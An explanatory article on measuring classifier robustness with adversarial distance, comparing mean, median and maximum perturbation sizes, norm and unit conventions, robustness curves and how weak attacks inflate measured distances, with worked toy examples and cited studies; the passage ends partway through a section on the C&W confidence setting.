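# Mean and maximum adversarial distance: what each measures and what each hides in robustness studies

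## What is adversarial distance, and which numbers summarise it?

Adversarial distance is the size of the change that turns an input a classifier gets right into one it gets wrong. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. It computes a score for every label and returns the one with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make good networks mislabel every image they tried, with changes a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a term still in use.

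An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. An attack run on a thousand test images returns up to a thousand distances, too many to list in a table, so studies reduce them to one number, most often the mean and sometimes the median or the maximum. The interpretation of that number depends on a few definitions.

### A change to two pixels

A toy example uses an image with two grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The original image is (0.2, 0.5). A classifier adds the two values and returns "bright" if the sum is 1 or more and "dark" otherwise. The sum here is 0.7, so the label is "dark", which we assume is correct.

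Now an attack changes the image to (0.5, 0.9). The sum is 1.4, the label flips to "bright", and the attack has produced an adversarial example. One pixel moved by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, so the Euclidean distance between the two images, also written L2, is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5.$$

For a real image the sum under the root has hundreds or thousands of terms instead of two, and nothing else changes.

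The 0.5 is the found distance: the size of the change that this attack actually made. It is larger than it needed to be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for a classifier with a straight boundary, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$: the nearest point on the boundary lies at distance $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. Here $f$ is the sum of the pixels minus 1, which makes $f(x)=-0.3$ and $\|w\|_2=\sqrt{2}$, and the answer is about 0.21. (Adding 0.15 to each pixel does it.) That is the minimal distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify this input:

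$$d^*(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The found distance of a successful attack can equal the minimal distance but never fall below it.

Nobody has a formula for $d^*$ in a real network. The method of Szegedy and colleagues would find the exact minimum if the network's loss function (its measure of error) were convex, or bowl-shaped, but it generally isn't. DeepFool, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the formula above, treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. They acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, call finding the true minimum "close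 to impossible in any practical setting" and recommend running many attacks and keeping the smallest result for each input. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did construct adversarial examples of provably minimal size, using formal verification, which proves statements about a network instead of testing them. This let them show that one defence, adversarial retraining, increased the required distance by a factor of 4.2. Most studies report the distances their attacks found, without proof that these are minimal.

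### Balls, budgets and the two kinds of attack

Many robustness claims fix in advance how far an input may be changed. This limit is called the budget, written ε, and the set of all inputs within ε of the original is the norm-bounded ball around it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input within ε of the original.

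In the two-pixel case the ball is a disc. Around (0.2, 0.5), a disc of radius 0.2 contains only "dark" images. A disc of radius 0.3 contains (0.35, 0.65), which the classifier labels "bright". The classifier is therefore not robust at (0.2, 0.5) for ε = 0.3, although the attack that landed at distance 0.5 did not show this.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack searches for a misclassified input within a given radius ε of the original, so its result for each input is a yes or a no. A minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest misclassified input, with no preset radius, and returns a distance. The distance is more informative because it gives the yes or no for every ε.

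The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack produced a misclassification. Robust accuracy looks at the same matter from the model's side: it is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, slightly simplified, for N test inputs it is

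$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left[d^*(x_i)>\varepsilon\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. (Plot this against ε and you have the robustness–perturbation curve.) In practice researchers have to put found distances where the formula has $d^*$. Since those can only be too large, some inputs seem to survive a budget that would in fact break them. Attacks therefore estimate robust accuracy from above.

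Researchers need a convention for inputs that the model misclassifies before any perturbation. The formula for robust accuracy gives these inputs distance zero and counts them as failures. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead measure the change needed to flip the model's label, right or wrong, and note that their average is larger than that of Szegedy and colleagues for this reason. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the issue on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by attacking only images that the network had classified correctly. Two means reported for "the test set" may therefore be averages over different sets of inputs.

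### The maximum over inputs and the L∞ norm

The word "maximum" is confusing here because the field uses it for two unrelated things. One is a maximum over the pixels of a single image, given by the L∞ norm. Attacks commonly use this norm as well as L2, and Carlini and Wagner define it as the largest change to any single coordinate. In the two-pixel example, the changes are 0.3 and 0.4, so the L∞ distance is 0.4.

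The maximum adversarial distance, like the mean, is taken over test inputs. If an attack on ten images gives ten L2 distances, the maximum is the largest of the ten. Either summary can also be computed from L∞ distances, because the norm only determines how each change is measured before the distances are summarised.

"Worst case" can mislead in the same way. In Carlini and Wagner's tables, the best, average and worst cases are attacks aimed at the easiest wrong label for each image, a random wrong label, and the hardest one. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the mean distances over images for their L2 attack are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The worst-case figure of 2.60 is therefore the average distance to the hardest label, and some images presumably needed more.

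### Units

The same change can appear in print as several quite different numbers. Here is the two-pixel change again, under five conventions.

| Convention | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| L2, pixels from 0 to 1 | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.50 |
| L2, pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.50 × 255 | 127.5 |
| Root-mean-square per pixel, 0 to 1 | 0.50 / √2 | 0.35 |
| Mean squared difference, 0 to 1 | 0.25 / 2 | 0.125 |
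| L2 divided by the original's own L2 norm | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.93 |

Differences in pixel scale are the easiest to correct for. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most papers rescale them to the range 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner, for example, state that switching one grey pixel from full on to full off is a change of 1.0, "not 255". *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses the 0 to 255 scale, so its L∞ budget of 20 is about 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale.

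Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel: they divide the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root. MNIST images have 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so one multiplies their figures by 28 to get L2 distances. Their table runs from 0.058 to 0.14, which becomes roughly 1.6 to 3.9. Without the conversion, 0.058 looks like a network more than twenty times as fragile as the one for which Carlini and Wagner report 1.36. (To add to the confusion, Carlini and Wagner describe L2 in passing as the "root-mean-square" distance, although they don't divide by the number of pixels.)

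Neither of these conversions can change which of two models ranks higher on the same test images, since each multiplies every distance by the same constant. Dividing each distance by the norm of its own image can change the ranking, because it gives dark images (small norm) more weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average these ratios and get 0.20 for LeNet, a small network, on MNIST, meaning that the change is on average a fifth as long as the image vector. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet they get 0.0019. The ratios make it easier to compare datasets with large and small images. Suppose two images have norms 5 and 10. A model with minimal distances 1.0 and 1.0 has a mean of 1.0 and a relative mean of 0.15. Another model, with 0.5 and 1.8, has a higher mean, 1.15, but a lower relative mean, 0.14. Converting a relative mean back into an L2 mean therefore requires the norm of every image.

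### Models A and B

Suppose two models, A and B, both classify the same ten test images correctly, and we know all the minimal L2 distances exactly. Knowing them exactly is unrealistic, but assuming it means the comparison doesn't depend on the quality of the attack.

| Model | Minimal distances | Mean | Median | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
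| B | 0.8 (five images), 1.0 (five images) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A is slightly more robust than B by the mean and far more robust by the maximum. But at a budget of ε = 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 60%, because four of its ten images have a minimal distance of 0.5 or less. (A distance exactly equal to ε counts as a failure because the ball includes its edge.) B still classifies all ten correctly, so it is the better choice against an attacker with this budget, despite its lower mean and maximum.

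That does not make B the better model in general. At ε = 1.0 A still has three images left and B has none.

The size of A's lead also depends on the units. Foolbox offers the mean squared difference as a distance measure, and averaging squares over the test set exaggerates the lead. The mean squared L2 distance is 1.85 for A and 0.82 for B, so a lead of about 11% becomes a factor of more than two. Foolbox also divides by the number of pixels, but that number is the same for both, so the ratio doesn't change.

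### How averages became the usual report

The MNIST table of Szegedy and colleagues lists the average minimum distortion for each network, meaning the average change that brought its accuracy down to 0%. Rauber and colleagues credit them with the first use of this average as a measure of robustness. A later replication, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), reports a mean distortion of 0.089 for one MNIST network and includes a histogram of all 900 distances, which most tables leave out.

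Fawzi and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the mean, or expected, minimal distance over the data. They prove upper limits on this quantity, which for linear classifiers depend on how far apart the means of the two classes lie. They contrast it with the older margin of a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap), which is the minimum distance to the boundary over the training points. On that measure B scores higher than A, 0.8 to 0.2. In their introductory example, with images of a single vertical or horizontal line, the choice of summary makes no difference for the linear classifier, because every image lies at the same distance from its boundary and the mean, minimum and maximum are therefore equal.

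Carlini and Wagner then used means to compare attacks. For each attack they report the probability of success and the mean distance, which they average over successes only. On the same MNIST network, their L2 attack averaged 1.36 and DeepFool 2.11. Here the smaller mean indicates the stronger attack, whereas in a comparison of models the larger mean is supposed to indicate the more robust one. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues' guidelines for evaluating defences listed the average or median minimal distance as one of the common definitions of robustness, alongside the worst loss within a given budget. The median, at least, is easy to interpret as a budget because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, it is the budget at which half the attacks succeed (0.7 for A).

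In 2016, Bastani and colleagues proposed fixing ε first and reporting two numbers instead. Frequency is the share of inputs with a minimal distance of at most ε, and severity is the mean distance among only those inputs. At ε = 0.5, model A has a frequency of 40% and a severity of 0.35, while model B has a frequency of zero, so its severity is undefined. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency more important in most cases and would use severity to separate models with similar frequencies.

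## How are the mean and the maximum related, and why do they diverge?

The mean minimal distance is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve, and the maximum is the budget at which the curve reaches zero.

To see why, take a single input with a minimal distance of 0.6. As the budget ε rises from zero, the input survives until ε reaches 0.6 and fails from then on. The range of budgets that it survives therefore has length 0.6. The same goes for any other minimal distance:

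$$d^*(x)=\int_0^\infty \mathbb{I}\left[d^*(x)>\varepsilon\right]d\varepsilon.$$

Now average both sides over the N test inputs. At each ε, the average of the indicators is the robust accuracy, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d^*(x_i)=\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

The identity holds for found distances too, as long as the curve comes from the same distances as the mean. The maximum needs no calculus. While even one input survives, the curve stands at 1/N or higher, and it drops to zero when ε reaches the largest distance in the set. (Scionis and colleagues end their area at the corresponding budget when they build an index of attack strength.)

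For model A, the area is a sum of ten strips, each the width of a range of budgets times the share of images that survive it:

$$0.2(1)+0.1(0.9)+0.1(0.8)+0.1(0.7)+0.1(0.6)+0.2(0.5)+0.2(0.4)+0.2(0.3)+0.3(0.2)+2.0(0.1)=1.0.$$

The last strip runs from 1.5 to 3.5, where nine of the ten images have already failed, and the remaining image adds 0.2 to A's mean. If that image had failed at 1.5, A's mean would be 0.8, below B's 0.9, so A's lead in the mean depends on that one image.

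If the distance for one of N inputs grows, the mean grows by 1/N of the increase. If that input already has the largest distance, the maximum grows by the full increase. The maximum can be anywhere from the mean to N times the mean, so 1,000 images with a mean distance of 1 could have a maximum between 1 and 1,000.

### Crossing curves

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, its mean and maximum are both at least as large. So when the mean and the maximum rank two models in opposite orders, their curves must cross. Curves can also cross when the two rankings agree. Model A has a larger mean and a larger maximum than model B, but their curves cross at ε = 1.0. B has 0.22 more area than A up to that point, and A has 0.32 beyond it, where B has none, so A's mean is 0.1 larger.

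Crossing curves can also have equal areas. If A's largest distance were 2.5 instead of 3.5, both models would have a mean of 0.9, although B would still be far ahead at ε = 0.5. Two different curves with the same area must cross, because neither can lie above the other throughout.

This happens with real networks. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured the distances for 12 MNIST digit classifiers, using formal verification instead of attacks and L∞ distances instead of L2. They used 100 training images and 100 test images, leaving out the ones each network already misclassified. For each image, they searched 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest within which the verifier could prove that no change flips the label. This budget is a lower bound on the minimal distance, usually within 0.002 of it.

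Two of these networks, relu_4_1024 and net_256x6, have almost the same mean on the training images, 0.073 and 0.071, but relu_4_1024 is more robust at budgets below 0.06 and net_256x6 is more robust at budgets of 0.08 and above. Even the order of the means depends on how misclassified images are treated. relu_4_1024 classified 93 of the 100 images correctly and net_256x6 classified 97. If misclassified images are counted as distance zero, the means become about 0.068 and 0.069, and net_256x6 has the higher mean.

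A third network, named net, has a much lower mean of 0.042. At a budget of 0.012 it is still robust on more of its images than relu_4_1024 (100% against 93%), but at 0.04 it is robust on fewer (49% against 66%). The gap at 0.012 is about seven images. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* compared the same two networks on 1,000 images and also found net ahead at 0.012, but by less than one percentage point (94.8% against 93.9%). At 0.04, net was behind by over thirty points.

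Crossings also seem common among models built to resist attacks. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models, at budgets other than its standard one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 models moved at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places under L∞.

### Why the maximum grows with the test set

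Suppose that minimal distances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of inputs that survive a budget ε is $e^{-\varepsilon}$, or 37% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3. This distribution is convenient because it is memoryless, which means that for any budget, the minimal distances of the surviving inputs exceed it by 1 on average.

That makes the expected maximum easy to work out. Start with n inputs and raise the budget slowly. With n inputs alive, the first failure comes on average at 1/n. With n − 1 left, the next comes after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until a single input remains, which lasts for another 1 on average. The expected maximum is the sum of these steps:

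$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx \ln n+0.58.$$

| Test inputs | Expected mean | Standard deviation of the mean | Expected maximum | Standard deviation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

Each tenfold increase in the test set adds about 2.3 to the expected maximum and nothing to the expected mean. The mean also becomes more precise as the test set grows, and the maximum doesn't. Its standard deviation stays near 1.3 however many inputs one adds. (Model A's maximum of 3.5 is quite ordinary by this standard.)

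Maxima from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. If a second model's distances are all 30% larger, its expected maximum on 1,000 images is about 9.7, slightly below the 9.8 expected for the weaker model on 10,000 images.

The expected maximum can't keep growing indefinitely with the test set, because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1. No pixel in any image differs by more than 0.5 from the corresponding pixel in a plain grey image with every value at 0.5, so every MNIST digit lies within √(784 × 0.25) = 14 of that grey image. If the classifier labels the grey image "8", every test image of another digit has a minimal distance of at most 14. The bound for 8s requires an image with a different label, but no two valid MNIST images are more than 28 apart. The expected maximum therefore levels off at or below 28.

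If distances were exponentially distributed with mean 1, the expected maximum would reach the upper limit of 14 only with nearly 700,000 inputs, and the MNIST test set has 10,000. In practice, the nearest correctly classified image of another digit sets a tighter limit for each input.

### The measured shape of the distances

How fast the maximum grows depends on the upper tail of the distribution, the few inputs with unusually large distances. The exponential was only a convenient assumption, and the measurements of Bosman and colleagues suggest something less extreme. They compared each network's distances with a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail and becomes a bell curve when you take the logarithms of the values. For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the observed and theoretical cumulative curves, found no significant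 departure from the log-normal.

An earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), reached a different answer. It tested whether approximate distances for 34 networks followed a normal distribution, using 100 inputs per network, and found no significant departure for 25 networks and a significant one for nine. The two studies used different networks and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Passing such a test with at most 100 images is also weak evidence for the distribution being tested, and the same set of distances could well pass both tests.

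The maximum depends much more than the mean on the number of images and the shape of the distribution. One of Bosman and colleagues' networks, relu_9_200, has a mean distance of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. If its distances followed a normal distribution with those values, the expected maximum would be about 0.17 for 100 images and 0.22 for 10,000. If they followed a log-normal distribution, it would be about 0.23 and 0.43. Two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can therefore have very different maximums, and a sample of 100 images gives little evidence about which distribution is right.

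The log-normal shape isn't universal. It did not fit most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, a standard defence. The verifier often ran out of time or memory on their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, so the shape of those distributions is uncertain.

Their tables show how much steadier a mean is than an extreme value. For five networks, they repeated the measurement on 400 further training images. The means changed by at most 0.005 (from 0.072 to 0.067 for relu_9_200), and one was unchanged to three decimals. The tables list minima rather than maxima, but both depend on a single image. For net_256x4, the smallest distance was 0.001 on the training images and 0.011 on the test images, an elevenfold difference, while the means were 0.072 and 0.067.

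The maxima of two networks may also come from different images. Bosman and colleagues computed the rank correlation of distances between pairs of networks, which is 1 when the images have the same order of difficulty for both networks and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On test images, the correlation averaged 0.39 over all pairs and was only 0.13 for net and relu_4_1024.

### Pairs of digits

Some of the spread in adversarial distance comes from differences between classes. A 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 4, so turning it into an 8 should take a smaller change. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured 100 images of each digit separately, and for most of their networks the distributions differed significantly between digits. They also measured the distance to each wrong label separately for images of the digit 9, and most of those distributions differed too.

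A single resistant class can pull the maximum well above the mean. Suppose nine digits have minimal distances close to 1.0 and the tenth has distances close to 2.0. The mean is then about 1.1 and the maximum about 2.0. If the tenth digit's distances double to 4.0, the maximum also doubles, but the mean rises only to about 1.3.

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, reported the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of distances over pairs of MNIST digits. They attacked LeNet with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, targeting each wrong digit in turn, which gives 90 source-target pairs. Attacking many images for every pair would have taken too much computation, so they chose one representative image per digit from 100 candidates, picking the one whose distances were closest to the average. Every attack succeeded,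 so the figures are not affected by failed attacks.

Because of this choice, the maximum is the distance for the hardest pair of digits, measured on a typical image. An unusually resistant image of a 7 can't set the maximum, because it wouldn't have been selected. That probably helps explain why the maximum for the base network, 3.84, is only 1.7 times the mean of 2.28. The distances are also larger than minimal distances, since the attack has to reach one particular label rather than whichever is easiest.

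Burkard and Lagesse then changed one training choice at a time. They also trained 100 copies of the base LeNet in the same way to see how much the figures vary between copies. The standard deviation over these copies was 0.03 for the mean, 0.1 for the minimum and 0.09 for the maximum. The brackets in the table below give each gap from the base network as a multiple of these standard deviations. The multiples are rough because the standard deviations have only one significant figure.

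| Change to the base LeNet | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of 100 copies) | 2.28 | 1.21 | 3.84 |
| AdaGrad, another training algorithm | 2.12 (−5.3) | 0.96 (−2.5) | 3.96 (+1.3) |
| Random removal of 20% of input pixels in training | 2.43 (+5.0) | 1.12 (−0.9) | 3.75 (−1.0) |
| Nadam, another training algorithm | 2.04 (−8.0) | 1.01 (−2.0) | 3.14 (−7.8) |
| Filters that move two pixels at a time | 1.60 (−22.7) | 0.87 (−3.4) | 2.79 (−11.7) |

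The AdaGrad model has a lower mean and minimum adversarial distance than the base network, so it is less robust by those measures, but its maximum is higher. The mean and the maximum therefore appear to rank the two models in opposite orders.

The reversal is probably noise, because the gap in the maximum is only 1.3 standard deviations, about what retraining the same network produces. The gap in the mean is 5.3 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to luck. Burkard and Lagesse use three standard deviations as their threshold for a real effect on the mean. Three rows in their tables, for the standard activation function, filter size and pooling size, describe settings identical to the base network, so each is a single retraining of it. The maxima in these rows are 3.71, 3.90 and 3.70, a range of 0.20, which is wider than AdaGrad's gap of 0.12. The means range only from 2.23 to 2.29.

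In the row for removed pixels, the directions are reversed. The mean clearly rises, and the maximum falls by an amount that could easily be due to chance. In the last two rows, the change in the maximum is well outside the noise and is in the same direction as the change in the mean.

Across the 100 copies, the maximum varied about three times as much as the mean. Some difference is expected, since the mean averages 90 distances and the maximum is just one of them. The difference would probably be larger if the distances varied independently from copy to copy, so retraining presumably tends to move many of them up or down together.

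These spreads come from one small network and one dataset, and other measures of robustness can be far less stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports extreme variance in certified robustness, meaning robustness proved by a verifier, between networks that differ only in their training seed. This may be partly because robust accuracy at a fixed budget is very sensitive to small changes in distance where the curve is steep. At ε = 0.8, model B is robust on half its images. Adding 0.05 to all its distances makes it robust on all of them, while its mean rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

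### When the distances cluster

In some cases, though, the mean gives nearly all the information. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task with two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1.0 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to decide which one.

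They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million further points. They then ran an attack that moves a point along its sphere, so that its true label can't change, and stops at the first misclassification. For points on the inner sphere, the mean L2 distance to an error was 0.18. That is very close for this space, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

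In an appendix, Gilmer and colleagues plot the distances for two other networks trained on the spheres and find them tightly concentrated around their mean. They conclude that the mean is approximately the largest ε at which a network is 50% robust, meaning that half the inputs have no adversarial example within distance ε.

That reading requires only that the mean equal the median, which is true of any symmetric distribution. The tight clustering also makes the curve nearly a step, so almost every input survives a budget well below the mean and almost none survives one well above it. Neither condition holds for model A, where only 30% of the images survive a budget equal to the mean, compared with 37% for the exponential distribution.

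The distances cluster because of the sphere's geometry. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose the misclassified region is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. A point's distance to the cap then depends only on its coordinate in the direction of the cap, so the distances vary around their mean by an amount on the order of 0.045. With a mean of 0.18, the largest of 10,000 such distances would be roughly twice the mean, compared with nearly ten times the mean for an exponential distribution.

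Gilmer and colleagues chose the mean for simplicity, and it let them prove that, among all misclassified regions of a given size, the cap has the largest mean distance. This limits the mean for any classifier with a given error rate. By their approximate formula, the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it. They tested this on 60 networks, with three architectures and five sizes of training set, and all came close to the limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure.

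MNIST doesn't behave like this. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that covers 1% of the MNIST images and has a mean distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network that they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but a mean distance of only 1.3. The distances on MNIST are also more spread out, at least in the L∞ measurements of Bosman and colleagues. The standard deviation is 0.4 to 0.7 times the mean for the five networks where they list it, compared with about 0.25 times the mean for the cap on the sphere.

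## Does a large distance show a robust model or a weak attack?

It can show either. A found distance is the minimal distance plus whatever excess the attack added, and the distance alone doesn't reveal how large each part is. One way to get an idea is to attack the same network again with something stronger. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, did this for several networks, using 1,000 images for each and trying a range of settings for every attack. These are some of their median L2 distances:

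| Network | C&W | DDN | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, trained with a provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensively distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

C&W is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and DDN is a later attack that needs less tuning. The new attack starts from a distant image that the network already labels differently and follows the decision boundary towards the original, whereas most attacks start near the original and search outwards.

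The first network looks more robust than the second under C&W, but less robust under the other two attacks. Its true median is at most 1.15, so C&W's figure of 3.24 is too high by at least 2.09. For the distilled network and the CIFAR-10 network, the choice of attack makes little difference. Brendel and colleagues list three common reasons why an attack performs poorly: poor settings, too few steps, and gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't point the attack in a useful direction.

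Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, seemed effective when it was tested with a weak attack. In the original evaluation, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0.5% as a training setting called temperature rose from 1 to 100. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their L2 attack, it succeeded on every image even at a temperature of 100, and its mean distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

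### One bad run

Suppose an attack finds the exact minimum for nine of model B's ten images but finds only a distance of 4.0 for the tenth, whose minimal distance is 1.0. B's mean rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and its maximum from 1.0 to 4.0, while its median stays at 0.9. B's mean and maximum are now higher than A's, which are 1.0 and 3.5, although neither model has changed.

In a test set of 1,000 images, the same bad run would add only 0.003 to the mean, but it could still set the maximum. A larger test set is also more likely to contain a bad run. If each run has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad run is about 10% with ten images and nearly 100% with 1,000. This is a second reason, unrelated to the model, why the found maximum tends to grow with the test set.

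Running the attack several times helps. Gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes things worse, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from several random points near the original. Another remedy is the one Rauber and colleagues recommend, keeping the smallest distance that several attacks find for each input. Take two inputs with minimal distances of 0.4 and 0.6:

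| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Second attack | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Smaller distance for each input | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Picking the attack with the lower mean would give 0.9, while picking the smaller distance for each input gives 0.5. The combined mean can't exceed the mean of the best single attack, because no entry in the last row is larger than either attack's entry for the same input. The same holds for the maximum. Over a large set of attacks, this per-input minimum gives the attack frontier, a yardstick for single attacks. Readers can't calculate the per-input minimum from two published means, because it requires the individual distances.

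Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, combined two attacks in this way on CIFAR-10. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error and which they stopped at the first misclassification. The other depended on the norm, and for L2 it was C&W. They compared the attacks on 20 images. C&W found the shorter L2 distance on most of the 20 images and PGD on some, but C&W took about 40 times as long.

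Their tests also show that large steps make the measured distances bunch at a few values and come out too long. The smallest L∞ step that an image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The mean L∞ distance for their ordinary network was 0.0052, or about 1.3 such steps. They used steps of 0.0003 instead.

### Distances that equal the budget

A fixed-budget L2 attack tries to maximize the network's error within a ball of radius ε, without minimizing the size of the change. The error usually keeps rising with distance, so the search tends to end on the ball's edge. The distance recorded for each success is then ε, or slightly less if a pixel has already reached 0 or 1.

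With a budget of 4.0, such an attack would succeed on every image for models A and B and return a mean and a maximum of 4.0 for both. With a budget of 5.0, all four figures would be 5.0. The mean and the maximum agree here because someone chose the distance before the attack started, whereas on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres they agree because the minimal distances cluster.

Siedel and colleagues found this problem in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular Python library. Its versions of PGD and of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, didn't stop when the label changed, so the researchers left them out. Their own early-stopping method gave mean L∞ distances of 0.0052 for the ordinary network and 0.0102 for one trained on randomly altered images. An attack that uses its whole budget of 8/255 would return about 0.031 for every success on either network.

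### L∞ attacks measured in L2

An L∞ attack limits the change to each value separately, which limits the L2 distance only loosely. If all d values in an image change by the full ε, the L2 distance is

$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, so d = 3,072. At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, an attack that changes every value by the full budget reaches the maximum L2 distance of about 1.74. An attack that changes only one value by the full budget has the same L∞ distance but an L2 distance of 0.031. A mean L2 distance of 1.7 for an L∞ attack with this budget therefore mostly shows that the attack changed nearly every value by the full budget.

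*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on ImageNet photographs with the same L∞ budget, 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, differed greatly in their root-mean-square change per value. The table converts these figures into L2 distances for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Attack | Root-mean-square change, 0 to 255 | L2 distance, 0 to 1 | Share of the ceiling |
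|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | about 10.7 | 44% |
| PGD with momentum (two versions) | about 12 | about 18.3 | 75% |
| FGSM | 16 | 24.3 | 100% |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves many values well below that limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are large for a few pixels and small for most.

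They studied transfer, which is whether an adversarial example made for one network also fools others. Longer L2 distances went with better transfer. When they stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, nearly all of the seven attacks they compared fooled the other networks about equally often. So a longer L2 distance here partly explains why some attacks transfer better, and doesn't show that a model is robust or an attack is weak. Ranking the attacks by mean L2 distance would put FGSM last because of its long distances, which help its examples transfer.

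### Longer on purpose

C&W has a setting, κ, that makes it go further than necessary. For a target label t, the attack minimises the distance plus a multiple of

$$f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\right),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's score for label i. With κ = 0, this term stops falling once the target label draws level with its strongest rival, and only the distance is left to reduce. With κ = 40, the term keeps falling until the target label leads by 40.

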